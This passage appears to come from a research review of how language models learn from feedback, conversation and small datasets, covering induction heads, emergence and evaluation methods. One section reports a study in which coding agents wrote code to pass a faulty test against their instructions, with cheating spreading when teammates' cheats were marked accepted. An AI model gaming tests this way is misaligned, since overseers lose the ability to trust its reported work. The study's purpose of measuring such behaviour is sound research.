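| playornotplay | 2 | 41.2 (+27.8) | 7.9 (+4.2) |
| BSU-SLIM | 9 | 39.6 (−1.5) | 15.2 (−9.7) |
| Bentel | 4 | 37.8 (+3.7) | 16.6 (−1.4) |

All four submissions with 2 billion weights got better at unseen kinds of game, while all seven larger ones got worse. The best small model, DAIR's other entry, scored 15.6, below the 18.0 of a model twice its size that had not been trained on the games. Training seems to have taught the small models skills that larger ones already had, such as keeping to the required format.

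In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) of the CityUoL team report that imitating successful games raised the share of games their model could complete from 29% to 86% on the development set. They also trained the model on single moves, then added a few examples that a larger model had either checked or deliberately spoiled for the smaller one to repair. These two steps raised the quality of play from 53 to 69 without increasing the share of games it could complete.

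Li, who built the playornotplay model, noticed that after training by imitation it still repeated Wordle guesses the game master had just rejected. Li therefore paired a valid guess with a faulty one at the same point in a game and trained the model to prefer the valid guess. The model stopped repeating guesses in a test on Wordle but began producing invalid words and duplicated answers, so Li used a second round of pairs to correct those errors. In the hidden rounds of known games, the final model still scored 10 or less out of 100 on each version of Wordle. Yet Wordle variants accounted for 82.5% of its improvements on unseen games, so what it learned transferred little to other kinds of games.

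Both teams got most of their improvement from transcripts of other models' games. Their results are therefore better evidence for learning from exposure to good conversations than for learning by taking part in them.

### Training a model to take advice

Two February 2026 papers from Google DeepMind describe ways to train models to learn within a conversation. Klissarov and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with language feedback. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) call theirs social meta-learning, after the psychologists' term for how children learn to learn from others.

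The set-up is nearly the same in both. A student model attempts a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model comments on the mistake and the student tries again. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from information the student doesn't have, such as the correct solution. The teacher is told not to reveal the answer, but Klissarov and colleagues found that it still did in about 0.3% of cases. The student earns a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise.

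What the student learns about a particular problem stays in the conversation, but the reward changes the weights. Over many problems, training reinforces whatever habits help the student turn a hint into a correct answer.

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics and tested it on other subjects with a teacher present. Its average score on abstract puzzles, programming and linguistic puzzles rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem and no teacher, left the average at 31.9%. Two thirds of the gain came from the linguistic puzzles, where the score rose from 42% to 56%. On ten other tasks with no teacher, including playing poker and solving a maze, the average gain was about five points, mostly from two tasks.

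In another experiment, the student also learned to predict the teacher's comments, as in Weston's forward prediction. At test time it criticised its own attempts without seeing the solution, and did better than a model advised by a teacher who could see it.

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, in conversations of up to four turns, and in tests it kept improving for up to ten turns. They also tried problems that a user reveals piece by piece, for example by asking what a journey will cost and only later giving the distance and the price of fuel. The untrained model solved 92.0% of the mathematics problems when it received all the information at once, but only 62.7% when it received the information in pieces. One-attempt training raised the score on problems given in pieces to 63.7%, and training with a teacher raised it to 69.9%, so most of the gap remained.

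The model rarely asked for missing information, so the researchers added an earlier stage in which they replaced some of its wrong answers with useful questions. To generate these questions, they showed the model the correct solution and told it to ask something informative. After both stages, it was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question about an incomplete problem.

The teacher in these experiments always has reliable information, but a user may be confidently wrong. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to accept feedback could make it too agreeable. They also point out that their method doesn't turn what a model learns in conversation into lasting knowledge.

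### Feedback or another try?

A model that gets ten attempts will usually do better than one that gets a single attempt, whatever the teacher says. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running thirteen models as both students and teachers. The student received only an instruction to revise its last solution in one condition, commented on its own work in another, and got comments from another model, without access to the solution, in a third. The table shows how many percentage points the students gained between the first attempt and the tenth.

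| Task | Told to revise | Own comments | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Programming | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| Abstract grid puzzles | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

Retrying alone produced about half the gain that students made with their best teacher. In mathematics, six of the thirteen models gained less from their own comments than from retrying.

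The figures for the best teacher are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose that teacher after seeing the scores, which favours lucky results. The comparison on the grid puzzles is also doubtful. Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights solved about 53% of the puzzles at the first attempt in the runs with its own comments but only about 11% in the retry runs, although feedback can't affect a first attempt.

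Retrying also gives the model feedback, because the program asks for another attempt only when the last one was wrong. A person using a chatbot has no program to check the answers, and ten attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which one is right.

Differences between students explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gains, and differences between teachers only 1% to 13%. A student's initial ability did not predict its gains well. In programming, GPT-OSS-120B went from 68% to 81% over ten attempts, while Gemma 4 went from 57.5% to 91%. The teacher still mattered for any given student, with an average difference of 9 to 16 points between the best teacher and the worst. In 30% to 41% of comparisons, the teacher that was worse at the task produced the better result.

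These findings bear on the DeepMind results. Klissarov and colleagues gave trained and untrained models the same number of attempts, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. But the untrained Gemini tended to repeat its wrong answer, so training may have helped partly by teaching it to try something new. The trained model's success with its own comments fits this explanation, since those comments contained nothing from the solution. The problems revealed in pieces are better evidence that a model uses what it is told, because it can't work out a fuel bill before someone mentions the price.

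### Learning from users' replies

After release, a model has millions of conversations with people, who often say what was wrong with its answer. Developers can use these replies to change the model's weights. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without asking for ratings. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

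The method shows the model the complaint and calculates how probable each word of the original answer would have been if the model had known about it in advance. The training signal for a word is

log [P(word, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(word, given the conversation alone)]

with both probabilities also taking account of the earlier words in the answer. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.05. The signals are +0.25 and −2.48, so training slightly strengthens "YES" and strongly discourages going on. This is one solution to the credit assignment problem that makes a caregiver's "what?" so hard to use, but it works only because the model already understands the complaint.

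The researchers applied the method to 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The table shows scores before and after.

| Model | Answers preferred by a judge model | Following instructions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion, trained by imitation | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
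| Olmo 3, 7 billion, also trained on preferences | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

These changes are small, apart from the first model's eight-point gain with the judge. The instruction-following test has 541 prompts, so a rise of 1.3 points means about seven more correct answers. The smaller Qwen3 also got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming questions, falling from 9.0 to 7.8. Still, the gains came from conversations that nobody had labelled. Older OpenAI models wrote the answers in those conversations, so the models in training were learning from other models' mistakes, much as Weston's network learned from recorded students.

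Other methods first sort the replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) separates new requests and praise from repeated requests, which may or may not explain what was wrong. Its most successful method uses the user's comments to rewrite the model's answer. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on about 186,000 replies, graded by how satisfied the user seems. It counts a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, but treats complaints about refusals with caution because users often object even when the model was right to refuse. Any method that learns to please users can also learn their preference for flattery.

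These systems learn from stored conversations, but *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains an assistant while its owner is using it. The system extracts from each of the owner's replies an evaluation of the assistant's last action and guidance on how to do it differently. A separate server does this work, so the owner can get answers without waiting for the training.

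## Which abilities appear that nobody designed?

Someone who trains an assistant on its owner's replies can decide what to reward, but the assistant may also learn things that nobody chose. The curious robots carried out commands that nobody had given them in training, and agents rewarded only for results invented their own codes. Researchers call such abilities emergent, but they use the word in different ways. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that some authors mean a sudden jump in test scores as models grow, while others mean any ability that nobody explicitly trained for. People also use the word for structures inside a network that nobody put there, and a claim of emergence needs a different test for each meaning.

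| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model to do this | Search the training data for examples, or leave them out on purpose and see whether the ability still appears |
| The ability appeared suddenly | Test many model sizes or checkpoints, using a score that gives partial credit, and look for a jump |
| The network developed this structure by itself | Look for the structure in a trained network and an untrained one, then remove it and see whether the behaviour changes |

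### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had learned Bengali although nobody had trained it to. Quartz quotes James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, as saying that after very little prompting the model "can now translate all of Bengali". A spokesperson for the broadcaster later told The Daily Beast that the model was PaLM, a large language model from 2022.

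Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali among the model's training languages. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data, BuzzFeed News reported. Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, so its training data included roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali. Even if each word took several tokens, this is as much language as a child hears in years. The linguist Emily Bender asked how anyone could test a claim about "all of Bengali", according to AIwire (2023).

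A few prompts were enough to get translations from PaLM, which is still somewhat surprising because Google had trained it to predict text, not to translate on request. But its knowledge of Bengali came from Bengali text. To show that a model could translate Bengali without such text, Google would have to remove the Bengali and train the model again. It would probably have to remove Assamese, Oriya and Hindi as well, since these languages overlap with Bengali.

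### Finding words in a stream of sounds

In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) converted transcripts of speech to and around children in 31 languages into individual speech sounds. They were interested in word boundaries, so they deleted the spaces between words and left only the ends of utterances marked. They then trained small GPT-2 networks to predict the next sound.

Keeping track of words should help with this task, because the next few sounds after "eleph" are nearly certain, but almost anything can follow "elephant".

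To test whether the networks kept track of where words end, Goriely and Buttery recorded the activity in the last layer after each sound. They then trained a linear probe to tell from this activity whether a word had just ended. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. Half the examples came from the ends of words and half from inside them, and they tested the probe on words that were not in its training data.

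Guessing should therefore score 50%, but probes on untrained networks scored up to 68%. The highest score was for Italian, where four vowels end 84% of all words, so a probe can do fairly well just by detecting those vowels. For French, where words end in a wider range of sounds, the untrained score was 51%. The trained networks beat the untrained ones in all 31 languages, so they had learned something about words beyond what a probe can detect from the sounds alone.

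The researchers also found word boundaries without a probe, using only the networks' predictions. One method puts a boundary where the next sound is hard to predict. Another puts a boundary where the network gives a high probability to the utterance ending, and this method most often worked best. Every utterance ends at the end of a word, so a network that learns how utterances end also learns something about how words end.

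About 180,000 words of speech were enough, and larger networks with more data did little better. A child hears that much in nine days to a month. But the networks had gone over the text more than 100 times before the researchers saved the first checkpoint. The networks also had an easier job than the robot DeeChee, because converting spelling to sound removes most of the variation in how people pronounce a word.

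A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. Goriely and Buttery found some indirect evidence that the information is useful. They grouped sounds into larger tokens using a network's predictions of where utterances might end, then trained a new model on those tokens. The new model scored 85.6% on one grammar test, compared with 74.7% for a model with ordinary tokens, but its advantage on BLiMP was less than one point.

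### How a model uses what it has just read

Nobody wrote a procedure for in-context learning into the transformer either. This ability lets a chatbot use a fact, such as a user's nut allergy, for the rest of a conversation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified a mechanism that seems to account for much of it.

A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head gives weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from those with the highest weights. Suppose a model has read this sequence and has to predict the next symbol:

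7 K 2 M 7

A pair of heads in different layers can do it.

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each symbol a record of the symbol before it. K now carries the information "comes after 7", and M carries "comes after 2".
2. At the final 7, a head in a later layer searches for a symbol that carries "comes after 7". It finds K and raises the probability of K.

The head in the later layer is an induction head. It works with any tokens, including ones that have never occurred together, so it follows a rule rather than relying on memorised phrases. Researchers therefore test for it with a string of random tokens that appears twice in a row. During the second appearance, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time.

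The rule sometimes makes a model's predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked predictions for the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After the induction heads formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter".

The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing the prediction penalty at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, the penalty at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15, so the model typically gave the right token a probability at most 16% higher than at the 50th. The difference rose to about 0.4, or a probability 49% higher, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. It then stayed at about that level.

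The researchers also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning to improve or merely appear at the same time. Networks with one layer normally can't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, in-context learning improved sharply in those networks too. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlational evidence.

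*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance on patterns in made-up sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights still did better than chance, so it must have had another way of using the context. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found one candidate, a separate set of heads that copies whole words or concepts. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

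### Do child-sized models get that far?

The estimate of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would rule out in-context learning in most child-sized models, since even the larger BabyLM track allows only 1 billion words of reading, counting repeats. Charpentier and colleagues, who cite the estimate for this reason, had hoped to test BabyLM models by putting instructions or examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from the context. This is also a problem for research on interaction, because a correction can help a model that can't use what its partner just said only by changing its weights.

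But newer work shows that induction heads can form much earlier. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, place the change at about 64 million tokens in their small GPT-2 models and about 2 billion in Pythia, a family of larger models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, then fitted a formula for the number of tokens N at which the heads appear:

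N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the batch size, the number of passages the model reads before each change to its weights, and C is the number of tokens in each passage. The number of weights made no reliable difference across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. B matters because when a model reads more between changes, its weights have changed fewer times by the time it reaches any given token.

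BabyLM's standard GPT-2 model reads 16 passages of 512 tokens at a time. The formula gives 574,000 × 5.74 × 10.7, or about 35 million tokens, so the heads should form during the first of the model's ten passes through 100 million words. If the model read 1,024 passages at a time, the figure would be about 480 million tokens, still within the ten-pass limit.

This is a prediction from models trained on web pages, and nobody has confirmed it for BabyLM text. The heads also need text in which pairs of tokens recur often and predictably enough. They never formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter. The effect of passage length may also depend on the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified task, the time the heads took to form grew with the square of the passage length, perhaps because longer passages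 only made the right token harder to find. In ordinary text, longer passages also contain more repeated pairs to learn from.

If the formula is right, a lack of induction heads probably isn't why BabyLM's standard model fails to learn from prompts. The copying that these heads do may not be enough. To answer a new question after three examples, a model has to recognise what the examples have in common and know the answer. BabyLM entrants already submit checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers could look for the heads directly in those.

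### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

The argument that large models gain abilities without warning comes mainly from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it had 13 billion weights. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it still did no better than chance with 175 billion. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause, but PaLM later did better than chance with a similar design and 540 billion weights.

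In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that steady progress can look like a sudden leap when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. Suppose an answer is ten words long and a model has the same independent chance of getting each word right. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance for one word raised to the tenth power.

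| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Accuracy per word rises by ten points with each row. On a test of 100 questions, the models in the top two rows would probably get at most one right, and a researcher might conclude that neither had learned anything. The model at 90% would then seem to have gained the ability suddenly.

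Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual progress, and on six tasks they found that small models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. They objected that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong. But multiple-choice scores hide progress too, which weakens the objection. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 5% to 30% while a wrong option has 35%, its score doesn't change. Aoyama and colleagues saw a small version of this with induction heads, where the right token moved up the model's ranking slightly before accuracy improved, because accuracy counts only the top-ranked token.

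Changing the score doesn't remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once a model's prediction penalty fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. It also reports Lu and colleagues' view that the supposed new abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that some jumps might be real and had asked for internal measurements of models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports abrupt changes inside small models, found with this kind of measurement.

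Researchers still disagree about which abilities count as emergent. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count if it jumps on one measure but rises smoothly on another, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness with which these abilities appear as contested.

Induction heads are a good example of a real jump, because attention rises abruptly even though it is a continuous quantity. The jump happens during training, at a point that a formula can predict and that doesn't depend on the model's size. An ability can therefore appear suddenly and still be predictable, although Wei and colleagues' definition treats suddenness and unpredictability as the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the jumps on tests that require a complete answer. Partial credit would have given warning of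 those jumps.

### Habits picked up from other agents

In-context learning also lets models pick up behaviour that their developers don't want. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass a test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

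Other copies worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the file showed a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. The agents' weights never changed, so the difference came from what they had just read.

Vaid suggests that the label acted as permission and that the teammate's code supplied a method, and there is evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 for agents with an empty file and no such sentence. But permission can't explain all the cheating, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172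 agents who then saw them still cheated.

The habit mostly ended with the conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file. Of those whose first file had shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether the habit would become permanent if developers used such conversations as training data.

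A few agents cheated when working alone, so contact with teammates did not create the ability to cheat, but it did make cheating common. A developer who tested only single agents would have missed this increase, just as testing one copy of a model doesn't reveal which letter a group will settle on. These problems may make the danger look greater than it is, because honest work could never pass the faulty test. Models differed widely. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

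Warnings from honest teammates could prevent most cheating if they came early enough. When the file contained one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

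## How do developers find out what a system has learned?

The agents that wrote code to fit a faulty test passed it without solving the problem. A language learner can also pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, for instance if the words in the right answers happen to be more common. Asking the learner directly doesn't help much. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that had never encountered the word "grammatical" could have learned plenty of grammar and still be unable to say whether a sentence was grammatical. Developers therefore rely on a model's preferences, output and internal workings, which support different claims.

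### Choosing between two sentences

In a minimal-pair test, a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Fourtassi uses the pair "the dogs in the park are jumping" and "the dog in the park are jumping". A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the model's probabilities differ only for the noun and for "are", the result depends only on those two words.

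| Sentence | Noun after "the" | "are" after "in the park" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs … are | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| The dog … are | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |

The grammatical sentence is 2.5 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, so the model passes. If "dog" were 20 times as common as "dogs" instead of four times, the model would fail, even though "are" would still be ten times as probable after "dogs" as after "dog".

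Word frequency can produce false successes too. If both sentences have "is" instead of "are", a model that hasn't learned agreement will pass because "dog" is the more common word. A careful test includes both versions, so that a model relying only on word frequency passes one and fails the other.

Length causes similar trouble. "Who did you see him?" is ungrammatical and has one word more than "who did you see?" Each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one, so a model with no idea of the rule will usually prefer the shorter sentence. Researchers can correct for length and frequency together with a score that Hu and colleagues call SLOR:

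score = (1/N) Σ [log P(word | earlier words) − log P(word)]

Here N is the number of words, and the second term is how common each word is in general. A word raises the score only if its context makes it more likely than usual.

Meaning is harder to correct for. GPT-2 gives "the moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "the moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues treat a sentence's probability as depending on how likely anyone is to express that message and how likely they are to make that error:

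log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(error)

If both sentences express the same message, subtracting one sentence's line from the other's removes the message and leaves only the error. The subtraction answers the objection that probability mostly reflects meaning, but only for well-matched pairs. Across about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, the two sentences' probabilities were correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when their meanings differed more.

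It also explains why no single cut-off score separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even with corrections for length and frequency, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. The same models got about 80% of matched pairs right, so matching helps modestly.

The human score also needs careful interpretation. For BLiMP, 20 people each judged 335 pairs, and the usual baseline is how well one person does. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the pooled judgement of all 20, which was right 96% of the time, may be a better standard. The best model trained on 100 million words is about three points below the usual baseline and ten points below the pooled judgement.

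### Words nobody has heard before

A child who says "two dogs" may be repeating something she has heard. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko Gleason showed children a drawing of a made-up creature called a wug, then a second one, and asked them to complete "there are two …". A child who answers "wugs" can't have memorised the plural, so she must have extended a pattern from other nouns. Children as young as four can do this.

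The network that talked with a simulated parent failed a version of this test both before and after its conversations. But the test used by Xu and colleagues was flawed because the longer form, such as "wugs", was right in all eleven pairs. A network could have scored 11 by always preferring longer forms, or 0 by always preferring shorter ones, whatever it knew about plurals. Items such as "this is a wug", with "wugs" as the wrong option, would reveal such a preference.

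Some invented words have no single correct form. The past tense of "veed" could be "veeded", "ved" or "vode", so Charpentier and colleagues measured how well a model's preferences correlate with people's. But a correlation doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are as high as people's overall. Suppose people choose the regular form of three invented verbs 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and a model gives it probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. The correlation is perfect, though the model never favours the regular form.

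A model trained on the web has probably read about wugs, so that word is useless for testing it. Even with a newly invented word, the answer doesn't show how the learner arrived at it. The learner could produce "veeded" by applying a general rule or by analogy with "needed", and people may do either.

### Combinations kept out of training

To find out whether a learner can recombine words it knows, researchers leave some combinations out of training. With three verbs and three objects, for example, they could train a robot on six of the nine possible commands and test it on the other three.

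| | cup | ball | shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **push** | withheld | trained | trained |
| **lift** | trained | withheld | trained |
| **drop** | trained | trained | withheld |

Every word occurs twice in training, so unfamiliar words can't explain a failure. A robot that remembers only whole commands has no stored response to the withheld command "push the cup". The closest commands it remembers, such as "push the ball" and "lift the cup", would lead it to do the wrong thing. The test works only if the room also contains a ball and the robot could just as easily lift the cup. If the cup were the only object in the room, a robot that ignored the noun would pass. Repeating the experiment with different commands withheld, much as ANNABELL's developers did with their questions, guards against a lucky choice.

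The withheld combinations also have to stay out of training in every other form. The curious robots may have heard some of their "untrained" commands as descriptions of what they had just done. Keeping test items out of training text is even harder. In *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2026), models completed 100 sentence openings such as "I like to play with my". The researchers excluded openings that began ten or more sentences in the training text, so a test opening might still have begun up to nine. They acknowledge that they also didn't control for shorter parts of the openings, such as "I like to".

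A model can also succeed through a shortcut if the wrong options are too easy to reject. In BabyLM's test of which objects are in which box, a model chooses from five options. Charpentier and colleagues built wrong options from the box's earlier contents, the contents of a neighbouring box and the result of the latest action, so that a model can't succeed just by repeating something from the text. Guessing would score 20%, so the storytelling model's 33% after practice is modest. The organisers also kept some tests secret until two weeks before the deadline, which left entrants little time to tune their models to those tests.

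### Looking inside the network

A network may contain information that doesn't show in its choices. Researchers look for it with probes, like the one that found word boundaries in streams of sounds. But a probe also learns during its own training. If one trained to pick out nouns gets "dog" right, it may have memorised that the activity for "dog" goes with the answer "noun", even if the network treats nouns and verbs alike.

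In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to test how well a probe can do by memorising. Each word gets an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be A, "cat" always B and "run" always A, and the researchers train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The labels correspond to nothing in the language, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Suppose a simple probe scores 95% on nouns and 60% on arbitrary labels, while a larger one scores 97% and 93%. The larger probe could have achieved most of its score on nouns by memorising, so the simple probe's result is much better evidence about the network. Goriely and Buttery's use of new words and untrained networks guards against the same problem.

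Researchers test whether the network uses what a probe has found by changing the network's internal activity. For example, they might shift the activity after "the dog in the park" along the direction that separates singular from plural, then check whether the network now predicts "are". Desai and Nair did this with question words. For a proper comparison, researchers also need to shift the activity equally far in random directions, because a big enough change will disturb any network's output.

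If the intervention has no effect, the network may not use the information, or it may have another way to do the task, like the larger model that still followed patterns without its induction heads.

A model's probe results also may not predict how well it does on minimal pairs. A 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Bunzeck and Zarrieß, found no relationship between how well probes could recover syntax from models and how well those models did on BLiMP, a minimal-pair benchmark.

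### Judging conversation

People can judge conversations, but they are slow and often disagree. Even when they agree, much of that agreement can be due to chance. If two raters each accept 90% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so a reported agreement of 85% would be only slightly better than chance.

A judge model can rate thousands of replies in the time a person takes to read a few. Bunzeck and Zarrieß used a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to decide whether each completed sentence was acceptable. They chose it because its verdicts matched experts' much better than comparable models' verdicts did. They gave it one sentence at a time and asked only for a yes or no, so its verdicts cover errors within a sentence but not whether the sentence would make sense as a reply.

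A judge that agrees with experts on average can still have a bias that affects a particular comparison. For example, a judge that gives higher scores to long replies will rank a wordy model too high. To catch this, experts need to check some replies from every model in the comparison, without knowing which model wrote them.

When the same model supplies both the reward and the final score, as Gemini did for Xu and colleagues, a rise in the score may mean only that the learner has adapted to what that model scores highly. GPT-4 partly agreed with Gemini, but that doesn't show that GPT-4 would have rated later remarks higher than earlier ones. Testing this would require having GPT-4 rate remarks from early and late in training without being told which were which. The comparison with recordings of real children is better evidence, because the children's remarks played no part in the reward.

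### Do small models know how to answer?

A reply can be grammatical and still be a bad answer. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperation that follows norms such as being truthful and giving as much information as the other person needs. In a 1996 experiment by Luca Surian and colleagues, children heard one puppet ask a question and two others answer it, then picked out the one that gave a silly answer.

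Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues turned this into a test for language models in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025). They used GPT-4 to expand the original 25 conversations to 2,250 and edited the results by hand. A model passes an item if, given the question, it assigns the good answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Norm | Good answer and bad answer | Four models, 100 million words (average) | OLMo, 3 trillion tokens | Children |
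|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough | Tea "with milk" or "in a cup" | 58% | 76% | 58% |
| Leave out the obvious | A friend who "goes to my school" or "wears clothes" | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | "I live in London" or "on the moon" | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | Asked about games: "I know how to play football" or "I know your name" | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | Asked about a dress: "It's pretty" or "I hate it" | 64% | 67% | 93% |

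Overall, the four small models scored between 58% and 70%, OLMo 79% and the children 86%. The small models fell well short of the children except on saying enough, where the children scored only slightly above chance. More text helped a great deal with relevance and the amount of information, but hardly at all with politeness.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only eight children were tested, with an average age of six to seven, and they answered the original 25 items rather than the models' 2,250. The models' scores may also reflect things other than a grasp of conversation. "I live on the moon" is an improbable sentence with or without a question before it, which could be why truthfulness was the small models' best category. Askari and colleagues acknowledge that word patterns unrelated to the context could affect the results. One check would be to score each answer with and without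 its question. If a model prefers London either way, the item doesn't measure its grasp of conversation.

### Better sentences, unchanged test scores

Training small models with parents' reactions made the models' own sentences more grammatical but did not change their minimal-pair scores. A developer who ran only the minimal-pair test would wrongly conclude that the training had no effect.

The same split can appear without any feedback. Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained models of the same design on 10 million words of different kinds of text, then tested how often the models completed an opening acceptably and how well they did on minimal pairs.

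| Training text | Openings from children's speech | Openings from web text | BLiMP | Agreement pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 58.6% |
| BabyLM's mixture | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4% | 82.6% |
| Educational web text | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 91.0% |
| Web sentences of up to six words | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 52.9% |

Of these models, the one trained on speech to children completed sentences best, while the one trained on full web text did worst at this but scored highest on minimal pairs. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues likewise found that models trained on Wikipedia text usually scored better on minimal pairs than models trained on speech to children, in English, French and German.

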